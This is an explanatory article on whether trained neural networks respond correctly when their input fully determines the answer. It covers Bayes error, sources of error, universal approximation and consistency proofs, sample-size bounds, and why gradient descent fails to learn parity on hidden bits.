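# Do trained neural networks respond correctly once they have all the information they need?

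## What does it mean for a network to have all the information it needs?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the text of a prompt, and computes an output, such as a label, a steering angle or the next word. Engineers train the network by adjusting its parameters on many examples until its outputs come close to the ones they want, rather than writing the rule that links inputs to outputs themselves.

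A common premise is that a neural network will learn to give the correct response if its input determines that response and it is trained enough. An engineer who accepts this will take a persistent mistake as a sign that a sensor or a document is missing, or that training ended too soon. The argument that driverless cars need only cameras, because human drivers manage by sight, relies on the same premise.

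### Training and testing

Training uses a loss function, which compares the network's output with the desired output and returns a number that grows as the match gets worse. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training examples in small steps. Each step calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is w(t+1) = w(t) − s · ∂C/∂w, where w stands for the parameters, C for the average loss and s for the step size. In practice, most engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates ∂C/∂w from a few randomly chosen examples at a time.

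A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which measures the network's performance on examples kept out of training. These examples normally come from the training distribution, which is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, that supplied the training examples. An ordinary held-out test will not reveal a distribution shift, which occurs when the situations met in use differ from that mix.

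Some networks choose actions instead of labels. Such a network is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a robot, a car or a player in a video game. Policies are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

### Researchers who have asserted something like it

Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, came close to stating the premise in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He said that anyone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He reasoned that no learning algorithm will help if no setting of the network's parameters solves the problem, but that if some setting does, "it's only a matter of getting the data and training it".

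Sutskever used the speed of human perception to argue that such a setting exists for vision and speech. *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of university course slides credited to him, gives the figures. According to the slides, neurons fire at most 100 times a second and people solve simple perceptual tasks in a tenth of a second, so the brain can use no more than about ten firings in sequence. Whatever the brain does in that time, "a big 10-layer neural network can do, too". The slides conclude that "success is guaranteed" if the network, labelled training set and computing budget are large enough.

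The argument supports part of the premise. If a person can name the object in a photograph at a glance, the photograph must contain enough information to identify it, at least for someone with that person's experience. The speed of the answer suggests that a short computation is enough. But neither fact shows that gradient descent will find that computation from examples. Sutskever relied on his experience of training networks for that claim, and he acknowledged in the same interview that the result might not be perfect.

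Ten years later, Sutskever sounded less confident. In a conversation with Patel (2025), *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also said that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think. If they do, ten firings in a row may do much more computation than ten layers of an artificial network.

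### Sufficient input and Bayes error

An input is sufficient if the correct response can in principle be worked out from it without error. Let X be the input and Y the correct response, both drawn from some distribution of situations. Then X is sufficient if there is a function g such that Y = g(X) with probability 1.

Where the possible responses form a finite list, there are two equivalent ways to put this. One uses the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X. For a sufficient input it is zero. The other uses the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule could reach from the given input, which is then zero as well. For a question with two possible answers, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give the standard formula:

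Bayes error = E[min{p(X), 1 − p(X)}]

Here p(x) is the probability that the answer is "yes" for input x, and E is the average over inputs. The best possible rule always picks the more likely answer, so it is wrong only when the less likely answer is true.

For example, a camera might have to tell red traffic lights from green ones when glare makes the two look identical in 10% of frames. If red and green are equally likely in those frames and the colour is clear in all the others, p(x) is one half under glare and 0 or 1 elsewhere. The Bayes error is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the conditional entropy is 0.1 bits. Under glare, a rule that always answers "red" and a rule that tosses a coin both produce errors in 5% of all frames, and more training data would not lower that rate.

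Adding the previous frame to the input can reduce the Bayes error. If glare never lasts for two frames and the light never changes between them, the earlier frame shows the colour and the error falls to zero. If half of the glared frames follow another glared frame, and the colours are still equally likely in those frames, the Bayes error is 2.5%. If glare lasts only one frame but the light has a 1% chance of changing between frames, it is 0.1%.

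Human uncertainty is a poor guide to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. Ushio and colleagues discuss an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whose labels in effect describe the pictures before shrinking. For a companion dataset, researchers showed people only the shrunken test images and collected around 50 answers for each. When Ushio and colleagues sorted the images into animals and everything else, the uncertainty in those answers implied a Bayes error above the 0.05% test error that an existing classifier had already achieved. Apart from sampling luck, no classifier can do better than the true Bayes error, so the small images evidently held information that people did not extract.

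### Why a history can be sufficient when a single observation is not

The traffic light under glare is a case of partial observability. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, use this term for any system whose observations contain only partial information about its underlying state. The usual remedy is to give the policy the history of observations and actions so far, instead of only the latest observation.

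One frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so it does not determine where the paddle should go. Two successive frames reveal the ball's direction and speed. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) considered a set of Atari games and could not identify any that were still partially observable given the last four frames.

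An engineer can supply the history as a stack of recent frames, or use a recurrent network, which receives one frame at a time and keeps an internal summary of the earlier ones. Hausknecht and Stone trained a recurrent network on a version of Pong with a flickering screen. Individual units in its recurrent layer came to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which can't be detected from a single frame because they involve motion.

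A longer history never raises the Bayes error, because the best rule can ignore the additions, but it does not always bring the error to zero. Tao and colleagues use a version of Battleship on a five-by-five grid. A complete record of past hits and misses does not reveal where the remaining ships lie, so no player can be sure of hitting one. But the record contains everything the game has shown so far, so it determines which shot is best on the evidence. The record is therefore a sufficient input if the correct response is the best available shot, but not if the correct response is a hit.

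### Where the remaining errors come from

Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained system's error, beyond what the best possible rule would incur, into three parts: approximation, estimation and optimisation. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, organise their review of current theory around much the same division, though they measure optimisation error on the training examples and obtain an upper bound in place of an exact sum. Both treatments assume that new cases come from the training distribution. A further term covers use in the world:

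error in use = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error + effect of distribution shift

| Part | Where it comes from | With the traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | The input leaves the answer open | Glare hides the colour |
| Approximation error | No setting of the parameters yields the best rule | The network is too small to pick out the lamp wherever it appears |
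| Estimation error | Limited data do not single out the best rule the network can represent | Every red light in a small training set happens to hang over a wide road |
| Optimisation error | Training stops short of the settings with the lowest training loss | The network still errs on training frames that other settings would get right |
| Effect of distribution shift | Situations in use differ from those in training | A new city mounts its lights sideways |

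A sufficient input removes only the Bayes error. The main difficulty with assuming that a network will then respond correctly is that other sources of error can remain.

The other terms can outweigh the gain from extra information. Tao and colleagues trained simulated walking robots, some with the full state as input and some with part of it hidden. The best reachable score with the full state is at least as high as with part of it hidden. But more often than not, agents with the full state and no memory did worse than agents with partial input and a recurrent network. The groups also differed in network type, so the result does not isolate the effect of the extra information. It does show that access to the full state was not what limited performance on most of those tasks.

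Distribution shift can also bring the Bayes error back, because whether an input is sufficient depends on the mix of situations. If the low winter sun raises the share of frames with glare from 10% to 30%, the lowest error rate a single-frame system can achieve rises from 5% to 15%. A camera input that was sufficient in a training set without glare would no longer be sufficient once glare appeared.

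### What "enough training" can mean

People who say that a network will eventually respond correctly may be thinking of quite different changes, each of which affects a different part of the error.

More data reduces estimation error. For families of rules that depend linearly on d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet cite a bound on this error proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data halves the bound. If some rule in the family fits every training example perfectly, the bound shrinks faster, as d/n up to a logarithmic factor. This is the case considered here, where the input is sufficient and the network can express the rule. However, deep networks are not linear in their parameters, so the bound does not directly apply to them.

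Enlarging a network reduces approximation error but does not always improve overall performance. In the pattern known as double descent, error on new cases falls as the number of parameters grows, then rises, then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces this pattern in both an image classifier and a linear model. If doubling a network's size makes it worse, a further increase might improve it.

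Further training steps on the same data can have a similarly delayed effect. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but does well on held-out ones only much later. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes the original examples, small networks that learned arithmetic on remainders. They reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training examples while held-out accuracy stayed at chance, and needed orders of magnitude more steps before held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that this sequence occurs in a form of linear regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. It also shows that the choice of training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. A network with a poor held-out score might therefore still improve with more steps, but the score gives no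 reason to expect that it will.

"Eventually" can also refer to time within a task. A robot in an unfamiliar house gathers observations as it moves around, which lowers the Bayes error itself. After a few minutes its history may be sufficient, even though its parameters never change.

If none of these quantities is limited, the premise is very hard to refute, because a defender can always answer a failure by asking for more. Real projects do have limits, and Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the number of examples from those limited by computing time. When computing time is the limit, a rough optimisation over many examples can give better results than a precise one over few.

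### Correct by whose standard?

The premise also assumes that there is a correct response and that training aims at it. Bottou and Bousquet define the best rule as the one with the lowest expected loss. If the labels in a driving dataset record what motorists did at amber lights, the best rule predicts what motorists do, including those who should have stopped. The same images might contain enough information to determine the lawful response, but the loss does not measure whether the network gives it.

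Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes a more recent claim that is related to the premise and takes this concern into account. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He says training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when the check is fast, can cover many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank solutions by degree. Many questions don't meet these conditions. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate.

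## Is there a proof that enough training leads to correct responses?

Mathematicians have proved that some ways of training a neural network can bring its error rate as close to zero as desired, given enough examples. The proofs assume that the input contains all the information needed for a correct response and that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. They give no general limit on how many examples are needed, and most rely on training procedures or network sizes that are infeasible in practice.

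### Can a network represent the rule?

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the classic example of a rule that some networks cannot express. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs determine the answer, so the Bayes error is zero, but a single-layer network cannot compute XOR.

Such a network multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2 and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To compute XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

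- Input 00 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- Input 10 must give 1, so w1 > θ.
- Input 01 must give 1, so w2 > θ.
- Input 11 must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. A single layer can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, however long it trains.

Adding one unit between input and output lets the network compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network whose hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. The result is 1 when one input is on and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are.

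They also trained small networks on XOR by gradient descent. One run found a solution after 558 passes through the four cases. Of hundreds of runs, only two failed. Both of those networks had two hidden units and ended in the same local minimum, a setting of the weights that small changes do not usefully improve. The output there was 0.5 for two of the four inputs, and further training only made the weights larger. So a network that can represent the rule may still fail to learn it, even with only four cases.

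In 1989 Cybenko, Funahashi, and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White independently proved that for every continuous function f on a bounded box of inputs, and every tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f everywhere in the box. This result is now called the universal approximation theorem.

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give a proof that shows how to build the network. A sum of sine and cosine waves can come within ε/2 of f, and each wave varies along only one direction in the input space. A hidden unit can produce a step up or down along any direction, so a group of hidden units can form a staircase that closely follows one wave. Adding the staircases together gives a network with one hidden layer. If the steps are fine enough, replacing the waves with staircases contributes less than another ε/2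 of error.

A yes-or-no rule is not continuous, because its answer jumps at the boundary between the two. Devroye and colleagues show that, for any distribution, the error rate of the best one-hidden-layer network still approaches the Bayes error as the number of hidden units grows. In the earlier error breakdown, this means that the approximation error goes to zero.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not how large it must be. For some functions, the approximation improves arbitrarily slowly as units are added. The theorem also does not cover training, because its proof builds the network from a known f, while an engineer has only examples.

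### Does the error approach zero as examples accumulate?

The relevant property is universal consistency. Let L(n) be a learning method's error rate on new cases after training on n examples, and let L* be the Bayes error. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) distinguishes consistency for one distribution, which means that L(n) approaches L* as n grows, from universal consistency, which means that this holds for every distribution. Universal consistency matters because an engineer rarely knows the distribution and can't check conditions on it.

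When the input is sufficient, the lowest achievable error rate, L*, is zero. The rigorous form of the premise is therefore that the error rate of a universally consistent method approaches zero as the training data grows.

In 1977 Stone proved that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent, which was the first proof that any method is. The rule stores all n training examples and gives a new case the most common label among the k stored inputs closest to it. Stone's proof assumes that, as n grows, k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions, so with a million examples the rule would use the nearest thousand. A large k averages out noise in the labels, and a small k/n keeps the chosen inputs close to the new case.

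When the input is sufficient, the Bayes error is zero. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that, as the number of examples grows, the one-neighbour rule's error rate approaches a limit no higher than twice the Bayes error, so in this case it also falls to zero. A method that only looks up stored examples therefore meets the same standard, and universal consistency cannot explain why a neural network would be a better choice.

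These results apply to inputs that are finite lists of numbers, including photographs and text, but they do not extend to every kind of input. *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces* (2019) identifies exactly which spaces of inputs allow a universally consistent method, and proves for the first time that some spaces have no such method.

Faragó and Lugosi (1993), in *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers*, proved the property for neural networks with one hidden layer. Their method chooses the weights that make the fewest errors on the n training examples. The number of hidden units, k, must grow without limit as n grows, but slowly enough that k·log(n)/n goes to zero. Setting k to the square root of n also works here.

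Growth in k removes the approximation error. The limit on k controls the estimation error, because a small network can label the training examples in only so many ways. As Devroye and colleagues present the argument for units that switch fully on or off, the probability that the chosen network is worse than the best one of its size by more than ε is at most

8 · (n·e)^(kd + 2k + 1) · e^(−nε²/128)

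where d is the number of inputs. The first power bounds the number of possible labellings, and the last factor reflects how unlikely any one of them is to look much better or worse on the examples than it really is. When k grows slowly enough, the last factor wins.

The proof assumes that someone can find the weights with the fewest training errors. Faragó and Lugosi gave an algorithm that does this in time polynomial in the number of examples, if the numbers of hidden units and inputs stay fixed. But consistency requires the number of hidden units to grow, and the running time is exponential in the number of hidden units times the number of inputs. Devroye and colleagues call this intractable even for the smallest toy problems.

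More recent work covers networks closer to modern ones. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) proves consistency for wide or deep networks that minimise the logistic loss, a smooth loss function commonly used for yes-or-no questions. It too leaves out how training reaches the minimum.

### Is there a proof for gradient descent?

Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, analyse gradient descent. Their network outputs a weighted sum of the outputs of a great many small parallel networks. The weights in this sum start at zero, and the weights inside the small networks start at random values. Gradient descent takes very small steps, and the number of steps is only slightly larger than one divided by the step size.

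Under these conditions, the expected squared difference between the network's output for an input and the average response to that input approaches zero, for every distribution in which the response has a finite mean square. If the input is sufficient and the answers are coded as 0 and 1, that average is the correct answer. Rounding the output then gives an error rate of at most four times the expected squared error, by an inequality that Devroye and colleagues prove.

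The proof's method limits what it can establish about networks in use. The weights inside the small networks barely change during training. There are so many small networks that some compute useful features by chance, and gradient descent only has to set how much each one contributes to the output. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning.

Guessing requires an enormous network, because the number of small networks must grow faster than n^(2d), where n is the number of training examples and d is how many numbers make up each input. With a thousand examples, n^(2d) is a trillion for inputs of two numbers and 10¹²⁰ for inputs of twenty. Successful networks in practice are far smaller, so something other than guessing must explain their success.

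The guarantee also depends on when training stops. Drews and Kohler cite an earlier result that, when predicting numerical responses, a method that fits every training example exactly can fail to converge to the right answers for some distributions. Their theorem supports adding examples and adjusting the training to match, but not running gradient descent for as long as possible on the same data.

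### What does the guarantee assume?

All these theorems assume that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Devroye and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption indeed". Frames from a single drive are not independent. The proofs also don't guarantee correct responses under distribution shift, even if the correct rule stays the same.

The guarantee also concerns the error rate, which is an average over cases. If a rare road layout appears in one frame in a million and the network always gets it wrong, this adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. The theorems imply that such an error will eventually disappear, but a network can have a very low error rate long before it does.

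### How slowly can the error fall?

Universal consistency describes the limit as the number of training examples grows, but doesn't bound how many examples a method needs to get close to that limit. Devroye proved in 1982 that no such bound could hold for all distributions. For any learning method and any number of examples, there is a distribution with zero Bayes error on which the method's expected error rate is as close to 50% as desired. This is one form of the no-free-lunch theorem.

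The proof is short. Take K equally likely inputs and assign each one the answer 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The input determines the answer, since the table of answers is fixed once the coins have landed. But the examples reveal nothing about inputs that are not among them, so any method is wrong on half of those on average. The probability that a new input is missing from the n examples is (1 − 1/K)^n, so averaged over all possible tables

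expected error rate ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/K)^n

A 20-bit input has K = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible values. After 100,000 examples, the formula gives an average error rate of at least 45%, so the error rate must be at least that high for some table.

In this result the bad distribution depends on n, but Devroye and colleagues also prove that learning can be arbitrarily slow on a single fixed distribution. For any learning method and any sequence of numbers a(1), a(2), a(3), ... that starts no higher than 1/16 and declines to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with zero Bayes error on which the method's expected error rate is at least a(n) for every n. With a(n) = 1/(16 + log₁₀ n), the expected error rate would still be at least 3.5% after a trillion examples.

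Their construction uses an endless list of inputs, each rarer than the last, and again sets each answer by a coin toss. After n examples, the method has seen at most n different inputs. The rarer inputs it hasn't seen are together common enough to keep the error rate above a(n). The error goes to zero, as universal consistency requires, but too slowly to be useful in practice.

Knowing that the rule has a simple shape does not always help. In an exercise, Devroye and colleagues ask the reader to prove that both results still hold when the inputs are points in a plane and the "yes" points form a single convex region, one without dents or holes. For a fixed number of examples, this is because the inputs may all lie on a circle. A polygon with its corners at any chosen inputs then contains those inputs and none of the others, so every table of answers is still possible.

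### How many examples does a rule need?

A more useful guarantee exists if the correct rule belongs to a known, finite set of candidates H. Suppose training returns a rule in H that fits all m training examples. The aim is for that rule to have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Consider a candidate whose error rate is above ε. It gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so the probability that it fits all m examples is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, where |H| is the size of the set. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

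m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Devroye and colleagues credit the underlying inequality to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even a very large set of candidates can require a manageable number of examples.

The table applies the bound to 20-bit inputs, with ε = δ = 0.01. A parity rule outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in a chosen subset are 1. XOR is the parity rule for two bits. A gate is any rule with two inputs and one output, and a circuit can feed the output of one gate into another.

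| What is known about the rule | Number of candidates | Examples sufficient by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: any table of answers | 2^1,048,576 | 73 million |
| A circuit of 19 gates, wiring unknown | At most 2^276 | 19,600 |
| A parity rule, bits unknown | 2^20 | 1,850 |
| Depends on only three bits, which three unknown | 291,840 | 1,720 |

For the arbitrary table, ln|H| is 1,048,576 × 0.693, or about 726,800. Adding ln(100) = 4.6 and dividing by 0.01 gives about 73 million training examples. For parity, ln|H| is 20 × 0.693 = 13.9, and the same steps give about 1,850.

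These numbers are sufficient, but fewer examples can be enough. For the arbitrary table, the coin-toss formula shows that memorising the examples and guessing the rest brings the average error rate down to 1% after about 4.1 million examples. No method can do better on average over all tables. For parity, a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules it out with probability one half. After 27 examples, the probability that any wrong rule remains is below 1%.

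The input is sufficient in both cases, so the gap between 4.1 million and 27 comes entirely from what is known about the rule in advance. But the calculation assumes that training returns a rule from the set that fits the examples, and it doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find a parity rule.

The bound is also of little direct use for large networks. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, a network with W parameters can express at most 2^(16W) rules, and the bound requires about 1,100 examples per parameter, or 1.1 billion for a network with a million parameters. Many networks do well with fewer examples than parameters, so the number of rules they could express must be a poor measure of how many examples they need.

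### What makes real tasks easier?

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576 possible images. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The classifier mentioned earlier could not have achieved an error rate of 0.05% on such photographs if the labels had been assigned arbitrarily. The task must have some structure that carries over from the training images to new ones.

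Smoothness is the best-studied kind. A rule is smooth if small changes to the input produce only small changes in the response. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) considered functions made up mostly of slow waves, meaning that the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave, is bounded. For these functions, a network with N hidden units can keep the squared error within a bound proportional to 1/N, so doubling the hidden units halves the bound, regardless of how many numbers the input contains.

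Smoother functions also take fewer examples to learn. McCaffrey and Gallant (1994), in *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*, show that for very smooth functions the typical error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Ko and Huo report that for yes-or-no questions whose underlying probabilities meet Barron's condition, the error of Faragó and Lugosi's networks approaches the Bayes error at a rate of n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the excess error takes 16 times as many examples.

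A second kind of structure is a rule that combines many small parts. *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) studies networks trained by gradient descent on n examples. For suitably smooth functions of d inputs, the expected squared error falls at a rate close to n^(−1/(1+d)). With 20 inputs, halving the error takes about two million (2²¹) times as many examples. But if the function is a sum of parts that each depend on only two inputs, the rate is close to n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes about eight times as many.

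The circuit in the table is an example of composition, in which simple steps build on earlier results. Knowing that 19 gates are enough cuts the bound from 73 million examples to under 20,000, even though the wiring is unknown. The same reasoning applies to any rule with a short description. If b bits are enough to specify the rule in some agreed language, there are at most 2^b candidates, and each extra bit adds about 69 examples at the 1% level.

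Ko and Huo use a related idea for functions of continuous inputs. They measure the complexity of a class of functions by the number of bits needed to describe any member of it to a given accuracy. They give conditions under which neural networks learn at the best rate any method could achieve for the class. Their result covers some functions with abrupt edges, which ordinary smoothness assumptions exclude.

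A rule with a short description can still be hard to learn through training. A circuit of 19 XOR gates can compute parity on all 20 bits, yet parity is as far from smooth as a rule can be, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. Results that cover gradient descent tend to need stronger assumptions, as Ko and Huo note in their review of earlier work.

An engineer usually can't verify in advance that a task has the required structure. Devroye and colleagues point out that one can't tell from training data whether, for instance, the probability of a "yes" is a twice-differentiable function of the input. But the engineer can measure the trained network's error rate. With 10,000 independent held-out examples, the measured rate is within 1.7 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence, whatever the network or the distribution.

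But a held-out test cannot show why an error remains. Devroye and colleagues state that for any method of estimating the Bayes error and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the estimate is arbitrarily poor. If a network is stuck at a 5% error rate, we may not be able to tell from the data alone whether the input is insufficient or the network has yet to learn the rule.

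## Can the input determine the answer and training still fail to find the rule?

Yes, gradient descent fails to find some rules in any reasonable time, even though the input fully determines the answer, a modest network can represent the rule, and a few dozen examples are enough to identify it. The best-studied case is parity on a hidden subset of bits. However, some networks find a rule long after progress seems to have stopped, and labels for intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable rule easy to learn.

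### Information and usable information

The definition of a sufficient input ignores how much computation it takes to get from the input X to the correct response Y. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes computation into account. It depends on a chosen family of predictors V, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it receives nothing. The usable information is then

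I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose X is two random bits, x1 and x2, and Y is their XOR. X determines Y, so X contains one bit of information about Y. But the best linear predictor gives each answer a probability of 50% on all four inputs, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the product x1·x2 is added as a third input, a linear predictor can calculate x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is the XOR, and the usable information rises to one bit. Computation on X can therefore increase the usable information about Y, even though it can't increase the ordinary information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a layer of a network may likewise hold a great deal of information about Y in a form that linear predictors cannot use.

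Usable information depends on the best predictor in V, whether or not training would find it. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of any subset of its input bits. For that family of networks, the input contains one full bit of usable information about that parity, but gradient descent may still extract none of it.

### Parity on a hidden subset

A learner receives strings of d random bits, each with a label. The label is −1 if certain fixed positions in the string contain an odd number of 1s, and +1 otherwise. The learner does not know which positions count.

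A simple algorithm solves this problem. Let v1 be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other positions. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, suppose that 110 is odd, 011 is even and 001 is odd:

- 110 gives v1 + v2 = odd.
- 011 gives v2 + v3 = even.
- 001 gives v3 = odd.

This gives v3 = 1, v2 = 1 and v1 = 0, so the hidden subset is the second and third positions. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations. It needs a number of examples proportional to d and a number of steps proportional to d³. The calculation in the previous section shows that 37 examples are enough to identify the right subset with 99% probability when there are 30 bits.

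The method requires correct labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats parity with some wrong labels as a separate problem and cites an algorithm for it that takes more than polynomial time. The results below concern parity with correct labels, for which a fast method is known.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explain why gradient descent has trouble with this task. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label, and ∇p(x) the list of how much the output would change with each parameter. For the squared loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

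E[p(x)·∇p(x)] − E[h(x)·∇p(x)]

The first term is the same for every hidden subset, so any information in the gradient about the subset must come from the second term. That term measures how strongly the labels correlate with ∇p(x).

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position counts for one rule but not the other, and flipping the bit there reverses the first rule's answer but leaves the second's unchanged. The inputs therefore form pairs in which the rules agree on one input and disagree on the other. Since the labels are +1 and −1, the average product of the two rules' answers is zero, so the 2^d parity rules, treated as vectors, are perpendicular to one another.

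The squared length of a vector equals the sum of its squared components along perpendicular axes. In the same way, the squared correlations between ∇p(x) and the 2^d parity rules add up to G², the mean squared length of ∇p(x). All the rules share this fixed total, so the average for each rule is G²/2^d. This gives the bound

variance of the gradient across possible subsets ≤ G²/2^d

The typical difference between the gradient for one subset and the average gradient is therefore at most G/2^(d/2). That is G/32 with 10 bits, about G/33,000 with 30 bits, and less than G/10¹⁵ with 100 bits. This last figure is far below the rounding error of the arithmetic normally used in training. Every subset then produces practically the same gradient, so training takes practically the same steps whichever subset is correct.

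The bound applies to every differentiable network, however wide or deep. A bigger network could have a larger G, but G² would have to grow about as fast as 2^d to make up for the shrinking signal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument from a single gradient to a whole training run by assuming that each gradient contains an error much smaller than the computer's rounding error. The number of steps needed to succeed then grows exponentially with d. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that a later version of this result holds only if an adversary chooses the errors. But Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a similar result for random errors. Their result covers networks whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of d, with limits on the learning rate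 and gradient size. If each step adds Gaussian noise with variance at least 2^(−d/10), then for large d, training for fewer than 2^(d/10) steps cannot raise accuracy more than 2^(−d/10) above chance.

These hardness results do not rely on any unproved conjecture, but they assume that each training step uses a slightly inexact gradient averaged over all inputs.

Kim and Suzuki prove, again unconditionally but with adversarial errors, that training on a fixed set of examples also fails when the hidden subset is a constant fraction of the bits. Their guarantee of failure becomes stronger as the training set grows. In a small sample, two parity rules agree slightly more or less than half the time by chance, which leaves some signal in the gradient. A larger sample shrinks these chance differences, so collecting more data can make the gradient less informative for this task.

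The cause also differs from the local minimum that trapped two of the small XOR networks described earlier. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tensor networks, which combine small tables of numbers in a tree. It proves that, for parity on all the bits, these models have no misleading local minima among their minimum-norm settings. A downhill path exists even from a half-learned state, but it may still be very hard to follow.

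### What happened in experiments

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to learn a parity rule on d bits. Its one hidden layer had 10d units, more than enough to represent any such rule. Accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Their second experiment used 28-by-28 images, each containing a straight line of random length, position and angle. The network received k images and had to determine whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. One part of the network gave each image a score, and a second part combined the scores.

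Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the whole network on the final answer alone for 20,000 steps. It learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three. They then added a label for the slope of each image. With these labels, the network quickly reached a good solution for every number of images they tried, in runs of 2,500 steps.

Parity on three known bits is easy, and so is recognising the slope of a line. The difficulty came from learning both through one final label. A correct score for one image helps with the final answer only if the scores for the others are also informative, so at first the gradient contains very little information about slopes. Measurements supported this explanation, as the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio became extremely small with three or more images.

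### Can a different network or training method succeed?

Abbe and Sandon also prove that if some algorithm can learn a task in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then stochastic gradient descent can train some polynomial-size network to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. Parity on a hidden subset is one such task.

The network in the proof works much like a programmable computer. Its starting weights encode a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and the training steps store information from the examples in other weights. The starting weights do not depend on which subset is hidden.

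This network succeeds partly because it trains on one example at a time. Its architecture and starting weights cannot fully explain its success, because the negative result covers every choice of both. A single example provides an exact equation about the hidden subset, and a suitably designed network can store it. Averaging the gradients of many examples mixes their equations, and almost all the information about the subset cancels out.

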